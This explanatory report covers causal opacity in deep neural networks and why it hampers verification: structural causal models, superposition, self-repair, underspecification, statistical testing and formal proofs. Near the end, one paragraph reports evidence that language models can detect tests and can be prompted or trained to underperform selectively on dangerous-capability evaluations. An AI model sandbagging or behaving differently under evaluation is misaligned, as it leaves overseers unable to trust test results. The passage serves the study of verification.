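# Causal opacity in deep neural networks and the problem of verifying them for high-stakes use

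## What causal opacity means

Causal opacity means that the users of a machine-learning model cannot understand the causal structure of its decision process. They can see its inputs and outputs, but cannot tell which internal factors produced a given output or how the output would change if one of those factors changed. Researchers apply the term mainly to deep neural networks, which underlie most current systems that read medical images, recognise faces or generate text. The opposite is causal transparency. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) argue that causal opacity prevents people from relying on such systems or verifying them, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

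A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in successive layers. The first layer holds the input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a chest X-ray. Each unit in the next layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In symbols, a layer turns a list of inputs x into h = max(0, Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. The next layer does the same to h, and the last layer gives the output, such as a probability of pneumonia. A training program sets the weights, so the designers do not choose any of them for its meaning. The program starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with known answers for many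 examples, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

### Structural causal models and three kinds of question

Talk of the "causal structure" of a decision process needs some way of writing causal structure down. The standard one is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. As De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, such a model has four parts. There is a set V of endogenous variables, the quantities of interest, and a set U of exogenous variables, which stand for everything that influences V from outside the model. There is a function for each endogenous variable,

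Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

which computes it from its direct causes, or "parents", PAᵢ, and from its own outside factor Uᵢ. Finally there is a probability distribution over U. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child turns the model into a directed graph. Most work, including that of De Felice and colleagues, keeps to acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads back to where it began.

A small medical classifier shows how this works. Dominici and colleagues mention a model that predicts heart attacks effectively by an odd route: it infers smoking from lung cancer, and heart attack from smoking. Suppose a hospital uses such a classifier, with functions and figures invented here for the arithmetic. Let L = 1 when the classifier registers lung cancer in a patient's record, S = 1 when it takes the patient for a smoker, and H = 1 when it predicts a heart attack. Three outside factors come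 from the rest of the record: A (a diagnosis of lung cancer), B (other signs of smoking) and C (other signs of heart trouble). The functions are:

- L = A
- S = 1 if L = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise 0
- H = 1 if S = 1 and C = 1, and otherwise 0

The graph is L → S → H. If A holds for 10 per cent of patients, B for 20 per cent and C for 50 per cent, all independently, the classifier classifies 28 per cent of patients as smokers (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) and predicts a heart attack for 14 per cent.

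Pearl sorts questions about any such system into three levels, and each level demands more knowledge than the one below it.

An observational question has the form "what is Y if I observe X = x?" For example, of the patients the classifier registers as smokers, what share does it also register as having lung cancer? The answer is 0.10 / 0.28, or about 36 per cent. Anyone with a log of the classifier's values could calculate this without knowing any of the causal arrows.

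An interventional question has the form "what is Y if I *do* X = x?" Pearl writes the intervention as do(X = x). It replaces the function for X with the constant x, deletes every arrow into X, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Under do(S = 1), an engineer forces the classifier to treat every patient as a smoker. The share with L = 1 is then 10 per cent rather than 36, because this classifier has no causal path from smoking to lung cancer. This answer cannot be determined from the log alone, because the same log could have come from a model with the arrow between the two variables reversed, where the answer would be 36 per cent.

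A counterfactual question is about what Y would have been in a particular past case if X had been x′. For a patient with L = 1, S = 1 and H = 1, one such question is whether the classifier would still have predicted a heart attack if it had not registered lung cancer. Pearl's procedure for answering it, which Dominici and colleagues adopt for their own models, has three steps. Abduction infers the outside factors in this case. C must hold because H = 1, but the probability of B stays at 20 per cent because lung cancer alone accounts for S = 1. Action applies do(L = 0). Prediction runs the altered model, in which H = 1 only if B holds, so the answer is 20 per cent. The corresponding interventional probability, for do(L = 0) across all patients, is 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5). The two figures differ because the counterfactual uses the fact that C holds for this patient. Calculating it requires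 the model's functions as well as its graph.

### The definition and the test

In an appendix, De Felice and colleagues define a deep neural network as causally opaque with respect to a user whenever that user cannot understand the inner causal structure of the network's decision-making process. Whether a network is causally opaque therefore depends on the user. The same network may be opaque to the cardiologist who reads its output but less so to the engineer who built it.

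The definition does not specify what "understand" means. Dominici and colleagues specify it using Pearl's hierarchy, so that a network's causal opacity depends on whether its users can answer interventional and counterfactual questions about its inferential behaviour. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree. A model is completely opaque to a user who can answer only observational questions, about which outputs go with which inputs. Dominici and colleagues place most deep networks in present research in this category. A user who can also answer interventional questions has an intermediate understanding of the model. Complete transparency requires the ability to answer counterfactual questions as well.

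By this test, the hospital classifier is transparent to any doctor who has its three functions, since she can repeat every calculation above. Suppose a deep network replaces it, taking in the whole record as a string of numbers and producing exactly the same predictions. The doctor can still keep a log, but she cannot work out the effect of do(S = 1) because she does not know which of the network's activations, if any, corresponds to S.

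The definition and the test do not quite coincide. If a network takes the patient's age as an input, the doctor can change 40 to 60 and read off the new prediction. This answers an interventional question about the model's behaviour, and a counterfactual one about this patient, even if she knows nothing of what happens inside the network. The sample questions that Dominici and colleagues give are of this kind ("what happens if I fix the feature age to a value greater than 50?"). They direct their main charge of opacity at networks that work on unstructured data such as images, where the inputs are pixels and there is no age input to change. De Felice and colleagues set a stricter standard by writing of *inner* causal structure. Running the model again gives the total effect of age on one prediction, but it does not show whether age acts directly or through an internal estimate of something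 like income, or whether the effect would be the same for the next patient. The stricter reading seems more useful for someone who has to vouch for a model on cases that nobody has yet run.

For the term "causal opacity", Dominici and colleagues cite Termine and Primiero's chapter *Causality Problems in Machine Learning Systems* (2024), in the *Routledge Handbook of Causality and Causal Methods*. Termine and Primiero object that technical writers treat causality in machine learning as a single problem. They see it as a family of related problems and distinguish three: causal opacity, causal interpretability and causal reliability.

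The phrase is slightly older than this definition and used to mean something else. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine (2022) said that causal opacity occurs when an AI system cannot reconstruct the causal chains behind the phenomena it predicts. Their definition concerns what a scientist can learn about the world from the model, while the later one concerns what a user can learn about the model. The hospital classifier is transparent in the later sense, because its user can see exactly how it works, but opaque in the earlier sense, because it represents lung cancer as a cause of smoking. The rest of this report uses only the later sense. The term is not very widely used: Termine co-wrote the taxonomy, the handbook chapter and both 2025 papers, and many other writers refer instead to black boxes or a lack of interpretability.

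### Semantic opacity

De Felice and colleagues' definition of semantic opacity is also relative to a user. A model is semantically opaque to a user A if and only if its decision-making process is based on features that have no interpretable meaning for A. Pixels are the usual example. Dominici and colleagues imagine a network that classifies a photograph of a person as "doctor". An inspector who wants to know whether the network exploits gender or race could ask what happens when she fixes the brightness of one pixel at some value. That question is well formed, but the answer tells her almost nothing about whether the network exploits either one.

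This is why De Felice and colleagues say that causal opacity depends in part on semantic opacity. An intervention changes a variable, and if none of the variables means anything to the user, neither will the causal relations among them. But a network can have meaningful variables and still be causally opaque. Suppose one internal unit reliably stands for "smoker", another for "over 60" and a third for "short of breath", and several further layers combine the three in a way nobody can follow. The user knows what the decision is based on, but not how changing any one of the units would affect it.

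In *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics*, a proposal for doctoral research on transport modelling, D'Elia (2025) also argues that equations for a model's mechanism contribute little if its features are meaningless, and that naming the features is of limited value if the mechanism stays hidden. D'Elia calls the second problem "mechanistic opacity", the difficulty of detailing how a model's components interact to produce its behaviour. This is close to causal opacity, but it emphasises the components rather than the questions a user can answer.

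### Causal reliability

De Felice and colleagues take their definition of causal reliability from the handbook chapter. A model is causally reliable with respect to some phenomenon if and only if the structure of its decision-making process is consistent with the causal mechanisms underlying that phenomenon. Causal reliability is therefore a relation between a model and the world, and does not depend on the user.

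Their example of the difference between the two notions is a classifier for coloured images of numbers. It predicts whether the number is even or odd (parity, P) from two named variables, number (N) and colour (C). The model's graph has an arrow from N to P and another from C to P. Anyone can read the graph, so the model is causally transparent. But colour has nothing to do with whether a number is even, so the arrow from C to P corresponds to nothing in the world, and the model is not causally reliable. The model might include such an arrow if most of the odd numbers in the training images happened to be green, because colour would then predict parity well enough to be useful.

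The heart-attack model fails in a different way. Both of its arrows join things that really are connected, and one of them runs backwards, since smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. It may seem puzzling that such a model could predict well at all. The explanation lies in what data can and cannot distinguish. Suppose that in reality smoking causes both diseases and is the only link between them, so that the true graph has arrows from smoking to lung cancer and from smoking to heart attack. By the ordinary rules of probability,

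P(L) · P(S | L) · P(H | S) = P(S) · P(L | S) · P(H | S).

The left side follows the model's graph and the right side follows the biology, but both are the same distribution. A classifier with the arrow backward can therefore fit any number of patient records exactly as well as one with the arrow the right way round. The two differ only under intervention. If people took up smoking, lung cancer cases would rise, but do(S = 1) in the backward classifier leaves L unchanged.

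Good predictions are therefore no evidence of causal reliability. The definition of reliability doesn't involve a user, so it also allows for a network whose internal structure closely matches the biology but that no one can understand. D'Elia calls causal reliability "orthogonal" to the problem of opacity but adds that the two are closely connected in practice, because a model that ignores real mechanisms tends to fail on data unlike its training data, and people who use it to reason about interventions will make mistakes.

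A transparent model can be useful even when it is unreliable, because its users can find its faults. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a set of rules that predicts a person's risk of heart attack from age and income. In a modified version, the rules also use gender to predict income. A user can trace the path from gender through income to the risk score, so she can establish that the model is unfair and remove the link responsible without settling what causes heart disease. Similarly, a user of the parity classifier who sees the arrow from colour has found the fault, whereas a user of an equivalent opaque network could judge it only by its accuracy.

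### Causal discovery

Causal discovery is the task of finding out, usually from data, which things in the world cause which. It differs from removing causal opacity, but the two are easy to confuse because both can produce a graph of named variables joined by arrows. Dominici and colleagues stress that understanding a model's decision process neither implies nor requires knowing the mechanism that generated the data. In their age-and-income example, the model's graph has an arrow from income to the risk of heart attack because the model's rules use income to compute the risk. The corresponding graph of the world lacks that arrow because, they say, there is no direct causal connection between the two.

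The arrow still describes the model correctly, because changing the income field will change the score. But a doctor who reads it as a claim about patients would conclude that a rise in income directly lowers the risk of heart attack, which the model can't support.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty. De Felice and colleagues note that methods using only observational data cannot in general guarantee a unique graph. The equation above is the simplest example, since two different graphs produce the same distribution. A model is in this respect easier to study than a disease, because its owner can intervene on it as often as she likes, without risk to anyone, and then restore it. A deep network's causal opacity is therefore not due to a shortage of permissible experiments. A model that is both transparent and true to the world needs the results of both inquiries. Dominici and colleagues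 design a network for transparency alone, while De Felice and colleagues design one that should also be reliable.

### Older accounts of opacity

Philosophers worried about opaque computation before deep learning became common. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, credit Paul Humphreys with bringing "epistemic opacity" into philosophy in 2004, in a discussion of computer simulations. A simulation is opaque in his sense because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". The computation has too many relevant steps for a person to follow.

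In 2020, Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of knowledge about a program: how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and input data. Causal opacity is mostly a lack of the first kind. A programmer can know every line of the code that runs a network, and the machine it ran on, without knowing what the trained network as a whole does with a patient's age.

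In 2022, Florian Boge drew a distinction specific to deep learning between opacity about *how* a network learns, meaning how training changes it in response to data, and opacity about *what* it has learned. Causal opacity, as Dominici and colleagues define it, is of the second kind, because their questions are about the finished model's inferences, not its training. Anders Søgaard similarly separates opacity about why a network gives a certain output, which includes causal opacity, from opacity about why training produced the parameters it has.

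Facchini and Termine distinguish three main types of opacity. Access opacity is a stakeholder's limited access to the elements that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling a system. Link opacity arises when a system provides too little information about the phenomenon it models, and they placed "causal opacity" in the older sense under this heading. They describe semantic opacity much as De Felice and colleagues later do. Their larger argument, against the received view, is that neural networks are not opaque in themselves and decision trees are not transparent in themselves. They point out that some neuroscientists of vision regard deep networks as more transparent than decision trees, because a network shows how something built roughly like a brain could carry out the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may find a decision tree and a deep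 network equally opaque, since neither helps explain the mechanism.

The later definition keeps this view by referring to a user. Of the three headings, access opacity is closest to the term's current meaning, because Facchini and Termine say someone has access to an element only if she can work out where it is in the system and what functional role it plays there. They say she may fail because the designers withhold the details, because she lacks the background, or because the structure is too complex for anyone to understand. Publishing the details addresses the first problem and education addresses the second, but neither helps much with the third.

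## Why access to every weight does not reveal the causal structure

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight, record every activation, overwrite any of these numbers and rerun the rest of the computation. Each activation is a fixed function of earlier ones, so the network is already a structural causal model in Pearl's sense, with the input as the exogenous variables and the activations as the endogenous ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) makes this point about language models and adds that the difficulties are almost the opposite of those in most causal research. An epidemiologist usually has to find the graph connecting variables she already understands, whereas the owner of a network knows the graph with certainty, down to single parameters, but most of its variables have no obvious meaning.

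The known graph contains only low-level variables, pixels and neurons, but the user's questions are about high-level ones such as sex, lesion and scanner type. A radiologist may want to know whether a classifier's verdict would change if the patient were male, if the lesion were absent, or if another scanner had taken the image. As with do(S = 1) in the hospital's deep network, an engineer cannot carry out do(scanner = portable) until somebody finds the matching activations and the values they take for a portable scanner. This is why Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, can call deep networks fully transparent in a mathematical sense and still largely unintelligible. Every weight is open to inspection, but in general nobody can interpret the resulting formula in terms of what it models.

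If every high-level variable had a neuron of its own, labelling the neurons would solve the problem. Trained networks are rarely so tidy.

### Features that share neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. The architecture fixes which neurons exist, but training determines how features are represented, and each feature may be a pattern across many neurons. Elhage and collaborators proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks spread features this way because it lets them represent more features than they have neurons. They called this superposition and studied it in small networks that had to fit, for instance, five features into two dimensions.

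Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an even smaller example, with three colours in two dimensions. Their numbers work equally well for three things that an X-ray classifier might register, each with a strength between 0 and 1:

- lesion: (1, 0)
- pacemaker: (−1/2, √3/2)
- portable scanner: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activations of the two neurons are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To recover a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A lesion alone at full strength gives totals of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the layer recovers only the lesion. A lesion and a pacemaker together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the layer recovers both features, but at half strength.

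If an engineer raises the first neuron by 1, the lesion total rises by 1 and the other two totals fall by 1/2 each. This intervention changes only one variable in the low-level graph, but three in the radiologist's terms.

Different inputs can also produce the same activations. A faint lesion alone, at strength 1/3, produces the activations (1/3, 0), and so does a full-strength lesion with the other two features at 2/3, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three features occur together, which is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any one input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for a layer of d neurons and n features that are either on or off, suitably spread directions allow recovery of every set of active features up to a size of order √d, and of most random sets up to order d/log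 n.

These results assume the directions are known, but someone who inspects a trained network sees its activations without a list of the directions or a count of them. Some features also have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests viewing a network in superposition as a compressed version of a larger, sparser one in which each neuron represents one concept. On that view, the graph the radiologist needs to answer her questions has more nodes than the one she can read.

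### Effects that depend on other parts

Even a complete list of features would not show how they combine. For example, if a unit computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises h by 1 when x₂ is 1 and does nothing when x₂ is 0, so no single number describes the effect of x₁ on h. With twenty on-off inputs, the effect of one could differ across the 2¹⁹ (524,288) possible settings of the others.

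Language models contain a less obvious interaction. Before computing their output they divide the whole list of activations by a measure of its overall size, so what any part contributes depends on all the others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the consequence for the score that a model gives to the correct next word. If a part contributes c to that score, and removing it changes the divisor from S to S′, the score changes by

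(S/S′ − 1) × score − (S/S′) × c.

For example, if the score is 10, the part contributes 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the part changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The score falls by less than the 0.5 the part contributed, even though no other part's output has changed.

### Redundancy and compensation

Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia if either of two internal detectors fires, and on a given image both do. Removing either one alone does not change the result, so an engineer who removes parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the result depends on the pair.

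McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer, a layer that moves information between word positions, by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one case they disabled layer 18, and layer 20 then raised the original answer's score more than it had before. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was at middle depth, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that this kind of compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off parts at random, but this model was trained without it.

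Rushing and Nanda found the same effect, known as self-repair, for single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in several families of models on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied widely from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They attributed possibly 30 per cent of the repair to the change of divisor and doubted that one mechanism could explain the rest.

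Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one mechanism and that nothing is being repaired. In four models that judged statements true or false, they set the main internal signal for the verdict to a series of strengths λ, from +1 (intact) to −1 (reversed), and measured what each of 81 downstream components contributed. For 68 of them the contribution followed a sloping straight line,

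E(λ) = own + γλ,

and for 52 of those γ was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights, because they oppose the main signal in the intact model and ease off as it weakens.

A network can seem to repair itself after a part is removed, even though its remaining parts follow the same rules as before. Suppose the output is y = x + w, where w = −0.7x. When x = 1, w is −0.7 and y is 0.3. If an engineer sets x to 0, y falls to 0. She has removed a part that contributed 1, but the output has fallen by only 0.3, so it looks as if something has made up the other 0.7. The difference comes from w, which rose from −0.7 to 0 because it still equals −0.7x.

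The evidence comes mainly from one task with one-word answers, and the researchers picked components whose vocabulary was legible, so it is too early to extend the explanation to self-repair in general. On either account, the practical difficulty is that the effect of removing a part does not equal its contribution in the intact network. A more encouraging result from the experiments is that one or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict, so networks do not always spread a function across many neurons.

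### Size and Søgaard's five properties

In 2024, Søgaard asked which properties of deep networks are each enough on their own to make a model opaque. He distinguished two kinds of opacity, inference-opacity (about outputs) and training-opacity (about parameters), and asked the question of both. He starts with a model that everyone regards as transparent, such as a small decision tree or a small naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each feature separately. He then adds one property and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

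| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values vary continuously | No | No |
| Non-linearity | Output is not just a weighted sum of inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal variables have no preset meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training proceeds batch by batch, in some order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

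Much of this is persuasive. A small decision tree is non-linear and easy to follow, so non-linearity alone cannot explain why neural networks are opaque. It is also hard to make a large network small enough to follow. Søgaard notes that some methods can prune 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

The claim that size is sufficient is weaker, at least for causal opacity. Søgaard holds that a naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is inference-opaque because nobody can keep so many variables in mind. Its formula, however, is

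log-odds = constant + Σᵢ log[P(xᵢ | 1) / P(xᵢ | 0)].

To find out what happens if one word in a film review changes, a user needs to look up only the terms for the old word and the new one. The rest of the review doesn't affect the answer. She can answer any interventional question about a named feature this way, even though she can't survey the whole model. Søgaard himself mentions online random forests as large models that people usually consider transparent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that size alone makes a model opaque.

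He answers the objection that the properties might cause opacity jointly by saying that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque. This is evidence that opacity requires size, but not that size is sufficient. The evidence also depends on his choice of examples. The inputs to his small models are words, colours and shapes, which already have names, and his example of an internal variable is mass, the product of volume and density. A tiny network on three pixels would be easy to calculate by hand, but the radiologist would still learn nothing about scanners from it. In the networks that concern her, size seems to matter because it comes with interaction and unnamed variables.

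### An algorithm that nobody wrote

Ordinary software can be enormous without being opaque in this way. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) discuss the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map. The program ran for over a month, checking 1,834 cases, and no mathematician can survey the resulting proof. But Appel and Haken had written the procedure, so they could say which case it was considering and how. If someone trained a network to classify the same cases, its owner might know which case it was processing but not the method it was using. Duede and Davey regard the training procedure, which students routinely program, as transparent, but the network it produces is opaque.

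Scientists used to derive a model's features by hand, but a deep network learns its own during training, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains in discussing Humphreys. A verifier therefore has no designer's list of variables to consult.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, doubt that one could recover a network's algorithm by studying how training produced it. They treat training as a complex dynamical system, like a population of predators and prey, and identify three difficulties. First, training is sensitive to the starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned under one recipe for random starting weights and failed under another that differed in a single parameter. Second, training contains feedback, because each weight's update depends on the current values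 of all the others and then alters their next updates. Third, training is sensitive to the data and their order. In another experiment they cite, an imperceptible change to one training image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Søgaard attributes training-opacity largely to a missing record of the order in which the training examples were presented. Stein and Raidl claim that a complete record would not remove it. They conclude that learning opacity is not a matter of access or cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible. They are convincing about access, since researchers with the full code and data still struggle to predict how training will go, but their argument does not fully support the claim about cognitive limits. On their account, researchers mainly lack the ability to anticipate the outcome without exact calculation, and a reasoner who could do the calculation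 in her head would not lack it.

Opaque training does not make the finished network opaque either. Søgaard points out that random starting weights could in principle match those of a trained network by pure chance, and this copy would be as hard to understand as the trained one. Training complexity therefore produces a separate opacity. This matters to a verifier because she cannot use the training process to work out the causal structure and has only the finished network to examine.

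### Whether the limits are only human

Some philosophers think a network is opaque only because of the limits of the people trying to understand it. Doboszewski and Elder quote Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz, who say that humans cannot follow the computations within reasonable time. Søgaard agrees that one could in theory print out every step and that complexity is the only obstacle. There is some reason for optimism, since a complicated network may have learned something simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports many such cases and attributes them to tendencies in training that favour simple representations.

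If this view is right, people cannot inspect an opaque network, but verification may still be possible because a machine can do the checking. Duede and Davey describe how this could work in mathematics. An opaque network proposes a proof too long for anyone to read, and a proof-checking program that mathematicians fully understand confirms each step. They argue that the result is mathematical knowledge, although the network remains opaque.

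A proof-checker works because it has an exact standard to apply. Some requirements on a medical classifier are equally exact, for example that changing the brightness of any pixel by less than 1 per cent must not alter the diagnosis of a given image. This requirement involves only variables in the network's known graph, so a program could in principle check it without anyone understanding the network. A requirement that the diagnosis must not depend on the type of scanner is harder to check, because someone must first identify which patterns of pixels or activations correspond to "type of scanner". A reader who could compute every consequence of the weights could easily handle the network's size, the interactions between its parts and the ways they compensate for one another, but she would still need images from known scanners to learn which pattern of activations corresponds to a portable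 scanner.

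## How hidden causal structure undermines verification and reliance

Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement over the conditions in which people will use it. An engineer can try to do this by inspecting the system, by testing it or by proving something about it. Inspection is of little help with a causally opaque network, which leaves testing and proof. The case for the claim by Dominici and colleagues that opacity prevents verification has four steps:

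1. People state requirements in human terms, for example that a diagnosis must depend on the lesion and not on the scanner.
2. A test samples a model's behaviour under known conditions, usually on cases from the same source as the training data.
3. Models with different internal causes can behave alike under those conditions and differently elsewhere.
4. A passed test therefore does not show which of these models one has, or whether it meets the requirement.

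The argument depends on whether models that behave alike in testing behave differently in use. If they do, a passing score does not establish that a model is sound, although it may well be.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a hospital wants a network that detects a lung disease on X-rays, and two suppliers each offer one. The first, the lesion model, responds to the lesion itself and is right for 95 per cent of patients with the disease and 95 per cent of those without. The second, the mark model, reports disease whenever the image has a small mark that one of the hospital's scanners leaves in the corner. Staff send most of the sickest patients to that scanner, so the mark's presence or absence matches that of the disease in 95 per cent of cases, and the mark model also scores 95 per cent.

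At a second hospital, half the patients with the disease and half of those without it carry the mark. The lesion model is still 95 per cent accurate, but the mark model's accuracy falls to 50 per cent because the mark correctly indicates whether a patient has the disease only half the time.

A tester could have told the two models apart at the first hospital by intervening on a single image, adding or erasing the mark while leaving the lesion alone. The mark model's output would have flipped, while the lesion model's would have stayed the same. This experiment needs only an image editor, but the tester would have to think of the mark first. X-rays also differ in text labels, patient posture, exposure settings and much else, and each would need its own experiment.

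The first hospital's test data can distinguish the two models if the tester has recorded the mark. In 5 per cent of cases the mark and the disease disagree, and the mark model is wrong in all of them. The lesion model is still right in 95 per cent of these cases, provided its errors are unrelated to the mark. If the mark had always agreed with the disease, the data would have contained no such cases, and the mark model would have scored higher than the lesion model.

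### What a passed test certifies

Testing can still put a precise upper bound, at a given level of confidence, on how often a network makes a particular serious error, such as missing a collapsed lung. If the network's true failure rate is p, its chance of making no such error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A network with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent would therefore have at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the test, so if no failure occurs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. In general, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure.

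The calculation holds only for the population the cases came from. If 30 of the 3,000 images came from a portable scanner, the same formula gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate for portable scans, and if none did, it gives no bound for them.

Because the formula makes no reference to how the network works, it can be used on an opaque network, but its result does not carry over to a new kind of case. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, similarly describe the standard test on held-out data as a guarantee about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. With 3,000 cases, the hospital would know each supplier's 95 per cent figure to within about 0.8 of a percentage point. A larger test would narrow that margin but would not distinguish the two models.

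### Training the same network many times

The two suppliers' models are an extreme case, and real training may not produce such pairs. D'Amour and colleagues looked for them directly. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Some of these models may work as intended and others may not, but their scores don't show which are which. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which a shortcut predicts the label so well in the training data that the most accurate model has to use it, so every retrained copy would have the same defect.

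They trained one network repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. After confirming that the copies scored alike, they compared them on "stress tests" that altered something relevant to use. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of how accurate it would be on the pixelated ones.

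In one of three medical experiments, ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease were trained on images from four types of camera and differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on 287 images from a fifth type of camera than on the standard test set of 3,712 images, and the difference in sample size could not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in calibration on the new one.

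Another experiment, which compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier across skin types, provides weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

The experiment closest to the scanner mark used the hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 networks, using three designs with five random seeds each, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well they identified these uncommon events. Doctors diagnose the injury from a blood test that most patients have in a routine morning panel, while patients who need closer watching often have extra tests at other hours. The hour of a test can therefore predict risk, though it mostly reflects how the ward is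 run. The researchers shifted the recorded times and, in a further version, also deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the networks' scores diverged. Two networks that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one involved different patients or moments from those that changed in the other. In a preliminary trial, a network trained without any timestamps matched the original score, so good performance did not require the shortcut.

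These results support the third step of the argument, though the medical differences are much smaller than a fall from 95 to 50 per cent. The kidney study is the most persuasive because the researchers intervened on the inputs, although they acknowledge that kidney function itself varies somewhat over the day. They also knew what to look for, since critics had already asked whether the model relied on hospital routine. Passing one stress test often did not reliably predict passing another, so a tester cannot assume that a model that handles the shifts she thought of will handle the rest.

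Work on language models since the 2020 experiments has added the further difficulty that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, was asked to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. It scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites evidence that developers can prompt or train language models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous abilities. This doesn't show that models do so without being prompted or trained to. But if a model's behaviour did depend on whether it was being tested, that feature would have the same value in every test case, like a scanner mark that always agreed with the disease.

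### Proving an output for every input in a set

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem for a network f as deciding whether

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

P is a condition on the input, and Q is a condition on the output. The usual requirement is local robustness, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as giving an image and any slightly perturbed version of it the same label. P then limits each pixel to a small range around its original value, and Q is the condition that the label stays the same.

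A toy network with two pixels shows how such a proof works. Their brightnesses, x₁ and x₂, can each be anything from 0 to 1. The network computes

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier begins by passing ranges through the layers. Both h₁ and h₂ must lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose, because it ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. The verifier therefore splits the problem. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Two cases have now covered infinitely many inputs, and nobody had to know what h₁ or h₂ stood for.

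Each added unit can double the number of cases to check. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that when the network and the conditions being checked are both piecewise-linear, an exact answer is always possible in principle, but tools often compute bounds instead to save time. Loose bounds leave more true requirements undecided, but they cannot make a false one look proven.

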